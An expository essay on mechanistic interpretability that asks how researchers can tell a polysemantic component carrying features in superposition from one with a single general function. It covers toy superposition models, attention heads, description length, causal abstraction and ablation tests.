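# Can Interpretability Tools Tell a Component with Several Functions from One with a Single General Function?

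## Two reasons why one component can seem to do several things

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's weights and internal activity to learn how it arrives at its output. They usually start with a small part of the network, such as a single neuron, and try to describe what it does. Often the best description they can find is a list. For example, some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to both poetry and dice.

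There are two possible explanations when a component seems to do several things. In the superposition problem, the component carries several unrelated things because the network represents more properties of its input than it has room to keep separate, so no single description of the component is right. In the level-of-description problem, the component performs one operation, but researchers have described it too narrowly, so each new case looks like an extra function.

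### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer ℓ as a sum:

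h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the network's starting vector, and each later term is the output of an attention module or an MLP block. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the network's output changes.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function to get its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

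Attention heads move information between positions, and each has two halves. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") scores how well each available position matches the current one and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the positions with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the best-known example, the induction head, at length. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If B came after A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Quanta Magazine (2022) illustrates this with a text about a Doctor Gigamuru. A head in an earlier layer has marked each word with the word before it. When "Doctor" appears a second time, the induction head's QK circuit finds the position marked "Doctor", and its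 OV circuit copies "Gigamuru" from there.

Neurons, attention heads and MLP blocks are components, meaning parts of the network that its designers built. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, such as the colour blue, that the network learned to represent. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a set of activations can take. A vector of activations is then roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature changes the associated behaviour. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature, which makes a component's functions hard to count, and they also dispute the formal criteria for "one function".

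### Polysemanticity and the superposition hypothesis

A component is monosemantic if it serves one feature or function, and polysemantic if it serves several unrelated ones. Most neurons in language models appear to be polysemantic. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) cites a project in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total. Polysemanticity could explain this result, but a short explanation would also fail for a neuron with a single unfamiliar function.

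Chan's main point is that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A network can therefore represent extra features with some interference, where the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. This trade-off is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

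Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial inputs x in which each entry was one feature. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then reconstructed it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training penalised the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

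The network had only two dimensions for five features, and how many it represented depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, until all five had their own directions, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The table gives those directions, scaled to length 1. The last column is each direction's dot product with A, which measures how much the presence of A looks like the presence of that feature.

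| Feature | First dimension | Second dimension | Overlap with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 |

Suppose A alone is present at full strength. The network computes 1.00 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and a negative number for C and D. Adding a bias b of −0.31 and applying the ReLU sets every value except A's to zero, which removes the interference. Now suppose A and C are both present at full strength. Their vectors add up to one that points exactly along B, so the network's output is positive for B, which is absent, and zero for A and C. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, two or more occur together on about one input in a thousand, so these errors are rare enough to have little effect on the network's overall performance.

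A neuron that carried the first dimension would respond strongly to A and weakly to B and E, even if the three had nothing in common. A better description of that neuron would not help, because there would be no common property to describe.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Random starting weights may assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Even so, Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see.

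### One function, described too narrowly

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave the rival explanation in a comment under a February 2023 forum post about one-layer transformers. Closer study had found that some induction heads match longer patterns than the simple A-then-B rule and also do some general copying, which some people took as evidence that the heads were not monosemantic. Olah disagreed, and gave the example of a neuron that someone declares a golden retriever detector but that later turns out to detect U-shaped floppy ears, which several kinds of dog have. The researcher's theory would be wrong, but the neuron would have had a single function all along. Olah thought that the new findings about induction heads mostly refined the account of one function in the same way, rather than revealing several unrelated ones.

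The floppy-ear account is also a better theory than a list of breeds because it makes predictions that the list does not. The neuron should respond to a floppy-eared breed that nobody has tested, but not to a golden retriever whose ears are outside the image.

The right description in that example uses an ordinary concept, which anyone who looks at enough pictures of dogs might find. A reader's comment under Chan's post describes a harder case. Imagine a direction in a network that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which is, loosely, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics notices that the direction becomes more active when the system warms up, but also when two separate gases mix without any heating. The direction looks polysemantic to this researcher, and collecting more examples won't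 change that, because the researcher lacks the concept of entropy.

Chan gives a mathematical example that needs no exotic concept. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximating each square with a few ReLU neurons. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond when x is large and also when y is large, and may conclude that each of them has two jobs. What they track is the sum x + y. Superposition cannot be the cause, since the problem has two quantities and the network has ample room for both. Chan adds that something like this seems to happen in networks that researchers have trained to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face.

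If an unknown concept could unite any list of things a component responds to, no evidence could show that the component is polysemantic. Researchers can address this problem by naming a candidate concept and testing the component on other instances of it. *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that researchers looked for a shared "sleekness" in a vision neuron that responds to cats and cars, and did not find it. Some concept nobody has thought of might still unite the list, so this kind of test can confirm a general function more readily than it can rule one out.

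The choice of inputs also affects how many functions a component seems to have. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic expressions, a narrow distribution (a set of inputs built for one task). He quickly found patterns and a partial explanation. The explanation no longer held when he returned to the full distribution, the whole range of text on which the model had trained. The components were also doing other things, and for many of them arithmetic was not the main one. Olah describes the investigation as casual and suspects superposition. Wider inputs would also have surprised someone who had tested the floppy-ear neuron only on golden retrievers, but they would have led to one better description of that neuron, whereas Olah found no such description for the arithmetic components.

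### Why the remedy depends on the diagnosis

If a component carries several features in superposition, researchers need to separate the features and study each one. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the component has one general function, they should instead look for a better description of the whole component.

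Splitting a component that has only one function divides a real unit. The floppy-ear detector becomes a spaniel part, a beagle part and a golden retriever part, each with a clear label, and the account omits the operation they share. Chan refers to a thought experiment about this by the researcher Lucius Bushnaq, known as the "fat giraffe". A network draws animals, and its later layers work only with about fifty quantities such as furriness, size and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on those layers might well return "giraffe" and "elephant" as features, and with a larger dictionary "fat giraffe", although the network uses no such categories to draw. Someone who set the fifty quantities by hand could make the network draw a unicorn, which a list of animals would not suggest. The example favours Bushnaq's case because this network does only one job. A language model handles a vast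 number of subjects and needs few of them at any moment, so sparse features are more plausible there.

Anthropic researchers made this kind of mistake in May 2023, when they described a small attention model that seemed to need more heads than it had and attributed this to superposition among attention heads. In fact, two heads could do the task perfectly, one by copying tokens and the other by lowering the probability of the tokens it attended to. Anthropic corrected the claim in July. The lesson, as a commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* put it, is that you "might just not understand the algorithm the model is implementing."

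The opposite mistake is to treat separate features as one general feature. Someone who wants a single description for the neuron that responds to poetry and dice might label it "pastimes". That label covers both cases, but it wrongly implies that the neuron will also respond to chess and fishing. It also makes it easy to miss that later parts of the network may use the two features for different purposes.

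Researchers alter a component's activity to find out what it contributes. Ablation removes the component's output, or replaces it with an average or with a value from another input, to see what the network then does worse. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with the value it had on a different input and measures how the network's output changes.

Both reasons can apply to the same component. Olah expects a model with enough capacity to give its most important functions their own attention heads, while less important functions share heads. Other heads fall in between, with one dominant function and some minor ones, and Olah concedes that these are hard to tell from heads with a single function. Induction heads may be among them. The view that they mainly do induction was based on informally reading their behaviour on many random pieces of text. A better description of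 such a head's main function would still leave some of its behaviour unexplained, and only that behaviour would need to be split into separate functions.

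## What makes it true that a component does one thing

Consider a hypothetical attention head that seems to have two jobs. In a story about Anna and Mark, when Anna's name should come next, the head attends to an earlier "Anna" and copies it. In a multiple-choice question where option C is correct, the head attends to the letter C in the list of options and copies that. Anthropic researchers have studied a real head that resembles this one.

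Whether this head does one thing or two depends on which descriptions count. If any description counts, the question has no definite answer. We can join any two functions with "or", so the head would have the single function of "repeating names or selecting answers". We can also split one function into two, so a head that only repeats names would have the functions of repeating short names and repeating long ones.

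Writing the two hypotheses as equations does not remove this freedom. Let x be the input and h(x) the vector that the component adds to the residual stream. A component with one function has the form

h(x) = g(f(x))

where f picks out one property of the input and g turns that property into an output. For the head, f(x) could be whatever the text requires next, and g would copy it. A component with several functions has the form

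h(x) = g₁(f₁(x)) + g₂(f₂(x)) + …

Here f₁ could pick out the name that should come next and f₂ the correct option.

Every component fits both equations. The sum becomes a single function if f(x) is the list of all the separate properties and g processes each entry and adds the results. A single function becomes a sum if we sort the inputs into kinds and give each kind its own copy of f and g, which contributes nothing on inputs of other kinds. The equations can therefore distinguish between components only if something limits what f and g can be.

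### Four requirements on a description

One requirement for the head to have a single function is that the same weights do the same work in both tasks. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by its query weights to get a query, and the stream at each earlier position by its key weights to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is their attention score. Suppose "about to write a name" becomes the query (1, 0) and "the name that should come next" becomes the key (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. If the corresponding features for multiple-choice questions also become (1, 0), every pairing scores 1, including a query from a question with a key from a story, and the head has one matching rule. If the multiple-choice features become (0, 1), they still match each other, but the mixed pairs score 0, so the head has two rules.

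A researcher can create a mixed pair by inserting the query vector from a multiple-choice question into the story about Anna. A researcher can also look at the weights directly. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) did this in *HeadVis*, an Anthropic paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads. They multiplied a feature by a head's key weights and checked which other features landed close to it. Features that are almost at right angles in the residual stream can still land close together after this step, and the head then responds to them in nearly the same way.

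A description of one function should also be shorter than a list of the cases it covers. "Repeating names or selecting answers" fails this requirement because it only lists the cases. A description that gives a name-copying head separate functions for short and long names also fails, because it contains the same rule twice.

A short description can still be wrong, so it must also predict new cases correctly. "Copies whatever the text requires next" implies that the head will also be active when the next entry in a form should be a country mentioned earlier, whereas the list of two tasks implies that it will not.

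Finally, later components should use the output in the same way. If they all treat the copied "Anna" and the copied "C" simply as tokens to make more likely, there is no reason to separate the two cases. If one later component uses only the names, to keep track of who is speaking, there is some reason to separate them. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) formally distinguishes grouping a variable's states by their effects on later variables from grouping them by how earlier variables affect them. The two groupings may differ, so a head could have one function judged by how it works and two judged by how the rest of the network uses it, and a careful description would then give both results.

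### A neuron that tracks a sum

The small multiplication network from the previous section, which computes xy as a quarter of the difference between (x + y)² and (x − y)², shows how these requirements work together. For a positive number s, one way to approximate the square with ReLU neurons is

s² ≈ ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) + 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

which is exact at whole numbers. Mirror-image neurons handle negative numbers. For x = 3 and y = 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, so the network computes (16 − 4)/4 = 3.

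One of these neurons has the activation ReLU(x + y − 3). A researcher who varies x or y while holding the other at zero may conclude that the neuron has two jobs, with activation ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(y − 3). The table compares the two formulas.

| x | y | One function: ReLU(x + y − 3) | Two functions: ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(y − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
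| 5 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The models agree whenever x or y is zero, so more tests of that kind would not correct the researcher's mistake. A single test at x = 2 and y = 2 is enough to reject the two-function model. The other requirements also support a single function, because the neuron adds x and y before applying the ReLU, and the network uses its output only to help compute (x + y)².

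Treating the sum of x and y as the neuron's feature makes the description simpler and loses nothing. The neuron does respond to both x and y, so someone could still insist that they are the real features and that the neuron mixes them. But a description in those terms would have to mention the sum anyway to predict the activation.

### Counting the bits

The length of a description can be measured in bits. Suppose a researcher tests the head that copies names and answers on 100 examples of each of six kinds of text, including stories and multiple-choice questions. In every example the head attends mainly to one of 64 earlier positions, and when it has nothing to copy it attends to the first token. Naming one of 64 positions takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64, so listing the position for all 600 examples would take 3,600 bits.

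A rule that predicts the positions can replace the list. Suppose the general rule, "attend to the content that the text requires next", takes 400 bits to write precisely, because it has to define what a text requires. A rule for one kind of text, such as "attend to the label of the correct option", takes 150 bits. These lengths are invented, but they show what the comparison depends on.

| What the researcher has observed | One general rule | A separate rule for each kind |
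|---|---|---|
| Stories and multiple-choice questions only | 400 bits | 300 bits |
| All six kinds, and the head copies in all of them | 400 bits | 900 bits |
| All six kinds, and the head copies only in the first two | 520 bits | 300 bits |

In the last row, the general rule needs an extra clause restricting it to stories and multiple-choice questions, which adds 60 bits for each of the two. The separate rules don't need this clause because they already imply that the head does nothing elsewhere.

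With only two kinds of text, the two-function model is shorter whatever the head does. The general rule has a fixed length, so it becomes the shorter description only when it covers more cases. A researcher who has studied a head on two tasks and reports two functions may therefore have given the best summary of the evidence but learned very little about the head.

Wrong predictions also lengthen the description. To correct one, the description must identify the example, which takes about 7 bits for one in a hundred, and then give the right position, which takes 6. In the second row of the table, the general rule's description is 500 bits shorter, so the general rule can make up to 38 more errors than the separate rules over the 600 examples and still have the shorter description.

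A vague general rule does badly by this standard because nobody can say which position it predicts. Luger and colleagues describe this difficulty in their own work. They lack a clear written description of a head that they could check against every example in a dataset to find exceptions, so they can only observe that the examples they have looked at seem to fit a loose template.

A weakness of this comparison is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language already has a short term for "the content that the text requires next", the general rule might take only 100 bits and be shorter even for two kinds of text. But someone could equally invent a short term for "a name or a correct option". The definitions of a description's terms should therefore count toward its length, and it is best to use the same vocabulary for many components, so that a term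 invented for one head brings little benefit. Entropy would pass this test because, although it takes some effort to define, it shortens the descriptions of a great many physical systems.

### Four cases

A component can perform one whole function, several functions in superposition, several functions without superposition, or only part of a function. The contrast between one function and several omits the last case and treats the second and third as one.

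| Case | What the network does | What this would mean for the head |
|---|---|---|
| One general function | The component performs the same operation wherever it matters | It copies whatever the text requires next |
| Several functions without superposition | The component performs unrelated operations and keeps their outputs apart | It writes names and answers in separate directions, and later components can read either one from this head alone |
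| Several functions with superposition | The component performs unrelated operations whose outputs overlap with each other or with other features | Later components need the output of other heads to tell the two apart |
| A fragment of a function | Several components together perform one operation | It supplies part of the evidence for "Anna", and the pattern is clear only when a researcher adds up several heads |

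The second and third cases differ in whether a researcher can alter one feature without changing the others. Englberger and Dhami give the example of two concepts that occupy perpendicular directions in a plane, where changing one leaves the other as it was. With three concepts in the same plane, that is no longer possible, and they interfere as the five features in the toy model did.

For a fragment, the equation h(x) = g(f(x)) is true of a sum of components, h₁(x) + h₂(x) + h₃(x), but not of any one of them separately. Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several attention heads in this way, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They do not count heads that cooperate on a complicated task as fragments if each head makes sense on its own. A head might also have one complete function and a fragment of another.

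Which of these cases are possible depends on whether the component is an attention head or a neuron. A neuron's output is a(x)w, its activation times a fixed vector. If a neuron responds equally strongly to poetry and to dice, it adds the same vector to the residual stream for both. A later component cannot distinguish the two unless it also reads other neurons.

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions:

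h(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ W_O W_V rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the residual stream at position j, αⱼ is the head's attention weight on that position, and the matrices W_V and W_O make up the OV circuit. In GPT-2 small, each head can write in up to 64 independent directions, so the vector it adds after copying "Anna" can point in a quite different direction from the one it adds after copying "C". A later component can distinguish the two vectors without using the output of any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition but a neuron cannot, because separating a polysemantic neuron's meanings requires other neurons, which they regard as superposition by definition.

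The claim about neurons depends on that definition. If superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons could represent two non-negative features, A and B, with activations A + B and A. The first neuron responds to both features, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and a later component can recover B exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first. Under either definition, a neuron cannot keep its meanings separate by itself, whereas a head can. When a neuron has several functions, a researcher must therefore look at other neurons to learn how the network distinguishes them, while for a head, its own output may be enough.

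### When almost any algorithm fits

A hypothesis about a component's function is a small algorithm, and causal abstraction formally defines when a network implements one. It requires a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Running the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm, even when a researcher forces part of the network to take a different value.

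Researchers usually test this by swapping values between inputs. For example, a text might say that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the next word should be "Juana". One proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The researcher runs the network on another text, whose giver is named first, and copies the part of its activations that supposedly holds this variable into the run on the original text. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now predict "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

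The variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and swap some of those coordinates. They normally restrict the map to linear functions, in effect rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, under fairly weak conditions:

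- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as texts do.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces unique activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store that value in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the coordinates back into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

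This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the task of predicting who receives the object, these maps reached 100% accuracy even with models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

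A high score with a powerful map would therefore not help to decide whether the head that copies names and answers has one function or two, because both the one-function and the two-function model could score highly. Two of the earlier requirements do help. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, so it failed to predict new cases. A map that memorises names is also long, and an honest description would include its length. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Counting bits provides a way to compare the two, though the result again depends on the language of the description.

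Simple maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check an enormous number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler operations produce XOR, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". A hidden neuron might compute "x or y" under the first explanation and something else under the second.

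The researchers found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each subnetwork's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in 535.8 ways. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

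These totals overstate the disagreement about what any one neuron does. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. A network that computes only XOR also has a lot of spare capacity, and it receives only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added operations, up to about four. This gives some reason to expect fewer rival explanations for a component studied on the full distribution. But the number rose steeply with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of subnetwork interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

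*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two reasons why several explanations can fit. Sometimes the data do not distinguish between them, and researchers need to restrict which explanations they accept, for example by penalising complexity. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. A stricter standard for explanations does not help there, and researchers need more targeted interventions. The two models of the multiplication neuron are an example of the first kind, since they fit all the data until someone varies both numbers together.

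### The same dispute about brain regions

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found apparent signs of a response. Neuroscientists have also argued for two decades about whether a brain region that is active in many tasks has many functions or one.

Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, describes a region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. It is more active when people look at words than at checkerboards, and one group of researchers concluded that its function was to identify the visual form of words. Other studies then found it active when people named pictures or patches of colour, or read Braille by touch. In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that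 the label was wrong. All of these tasks combine perception with action, so they proposed "sensorimotor integration" as the region's function. They wanted labels that would let researchers predict a region's function from its activity, and predict which regions a given function involves.

Klein accepts that a single general description can cover a component's different uses. Many computer programs use the same subroutine for Fourier transforms, which convert a signal into its component frequencies. An image program uses it to find detail that can be discarded, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The general description, that the subroutine computes a Fourier transform, is exact and applies every time a program calls it, although someone who saw only these two uses might think it had two functions.

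"Sensorimotor integration" is much less exact. Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex does something like this, so the label cannot explain why reading involves this region and not another. It is also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would contradict. Klein gives the example of a diesel truck's pistons, which normally drive the truck but slow it down by compressing air when the engine brake is on. One description that covers both is that the pistons speed the truck up, slow it down or keep it steady, but that is true of everything under the bonnet. Klein recommends assigning functions relative to a context. For example, a piston drives the truck when the engine is burning fuel, which is useful to know even though the piston does not always do this.

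It is also easy to describe an attention head too broadly. "Moves relevant information to where the model needs it" covers both copying names and copying answers, but it also describes most other heads. "Copies whatever the text requires next" is better because it excludes heads that copy something else, and a researcher could find a text where it is wrong.

McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, rejects both proposals as general accounts. Brain areas, like genes and organs, have multiple functions in different ways, and different kinds of area need different methods. The four cases above support a similar conclusion for neural networks, since a method that suits one case can mislead in another. Hensel, in *Poetic justice*, a commentary on McCaffrey, argues that Klein's view and that of Price and Friston are compatible. The Fourier subroutine makes this plausible,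 because its general description and its two specific ones are all true.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

On the realist view of explanation, a network runs one particular algorithm, and an explanation is correct if it describes that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this view to mechanistic interpretability as a field and rejects it in favour of a pragmatic view, which treats an explanation as a simplified model that people build to answer chosen questions. The explanation is good if it helps them predict and control the network. Whether a component has one function would then depend on what the researcher wants to know.

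The results on XOR favour the pragmatic view, at least for small networks, because thousands of candidate explanations met the usual standards. Accepting more than one explanation has a precedent in physics. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

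But a purpose determines only which question to ask. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from answering multiple-choice questions without harming its ability to write stories. The developer could change the head's key weights so that the head no longer responds to correct options. This edit will also damage the stories if names and options share a direction after the key weights, but it need not if their directions are separate. Whether they share a direction depends on the weights, not on the developer's aims.

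Both descriptions of the head lead to the same prediction of the next word in the story about Anna, so someone who only wants that prediction would waste time choosing between them.

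## Ablation: what removing a component shows

Ablation is the simplest way to find out what a component contributes. Researchers use several versions, which differ in what replaces the component's output.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Let h(x) be a component's output on input x, and let μ be its average output over a reference set of inputs. Then h(x) = μ + d(x), where d(x) is the part that varies from input to input.

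| Method | What replaces h(x) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Removes both μ and d(x) |
| Mean ablation | μ | Removes only d(x) |
| Resample ablation | h(x′) = μ + d(x′), from another input x′ | Replaces d(x) with d(x′) |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. Suppose a head adds almost the same vector on every input, and later components rely on that vector. Zero ablation removes the vector and does a lot of damage, even though the head carries almost no information about the input. Mean ablation does almost no damage because it leaves the vector nearly unchanged.

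Resample ablation removes the right information and also supplies wrong information. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares it with zero ablation on the same components. Given the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small's top prediction is "Yahoo". Replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place. Over many factual prompts, swapping this block's output had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it, measured by the average squared change in the model's preference for the right answer. Zero ablation ranked the block ninth among the model's 24 attention modules and MLP blocks, while the paper's comparison of the two methods ranked it first.

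### The cross-task test

To find out whether a component serves one task or several, researchers remove what matters for one task and measure the damage to others. Let D(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after they remove the components that matter for task B. The specificity gap for A is

D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

A large gap means that A depends mainly on its own components, while a gap of zero means that removing another task's components harms A as much as removing its own.

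The head from the earlier example copies names in stories and correct options in multiple-choice questions. The table gives invented accuracies for those two tasks and for arithmetic, where the head does nothing.

| Task | Head intact | Head removed, if it has one general function | Head removed, if it has two separate functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Multiple choice | 90% | 50% | 50% |
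| Arithmetic | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns have to be identical because, under either hypothesis, the head adds the vector for "Anna" in the story and the vector for "C" in the question. Ablation replaces that vector regardless of how the head computed it. Two hypotheses that give the same h(x) for every test input therefore predict the same damage. Mean and resample ablation cannot separate them either, because the replacements come from the same outputs.

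Testing more tasks makes ablation more useful, because only the general description predicts that removing the head will also worsen the model's performance on other kinds of text, such as forms.

Removing parts of the head could separate the hypotheses more directly. In a double dissociation, damage to one part harms task A but not task B, and damage to another part harms B but not A. Finding only the first effect is weaker evidence, because A may be the more fragile task. In the earlier example, the head with two matching rules used the query and key direction (1, 0) for names in the stories and (0, 1) for answers to the multiple-choice questions. Deleting the first direction would harm only the stories, and deleting the second would harm only the questions. A head that used (1, 0) for both could not produce this pattern.

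The result depends on which parts the researcher removes. "Anna" and "C" are different vectors in the head's output even if a single rule selects them. Deleting the output directions for names would therefore harm only the stories, and deleting those for option letters would harm only the questions. This double dissociation would show only that the head copies two kinds of token, which was already known.

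Guo and colleagues found a double dissociation between two whole components by varying the replacement prompt. In the first MLP block, a swap did much less damage if the replacement prompt asked for the same kind of fact, such as a person's citizenship, but only slightly less if it was about the same subject. In the attention module of a later layer, matching the subject reduced the damage, while matching the kind of fact had little effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads left the model's accuracy at giving synonyms unchanged. The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9B, where the same kind of ablation also harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms.

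An MLP block is already divided into neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the cross-task test on neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The neurons for the four domains were largely in the same middle and late layers, but the four groups overlapped little. Some MLP blocks therefore probably contain separable groups of neurons for different domains, although Han and colleagues removed neurons across the whole network rather than within one block.

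### Circuits for different tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied the test to circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, an easy set and a hard set of science exam questions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must predict who receives something.

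Testing every component separately on every example takes a lot of computation, so Li and Subramani estimated importance with two faster attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods compare an input with an altered version that has a different answer, then multiply the change in a component's activation by an estimate of how strongly the model's answer depends on that activation. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They ran this procedure first on attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then on single MLP neurons.

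| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap in percentage points (mean) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The same heads and MLP blocks are important across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. Two examples of the same task share few important neurons, yet removing a task's own neurons does far more harm than removing another task's, except in IOI, where removing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

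The size of MLP blocks explains part of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks with 9,216 neurons each. The top 10% consists of 24 components, and under EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks on average, whatever the task. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin its performance on any task, so we can learn little about what the blocks do from the small gap in this model. But the gap was also under 3 points in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contained many more attention heads. The higher average under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models.

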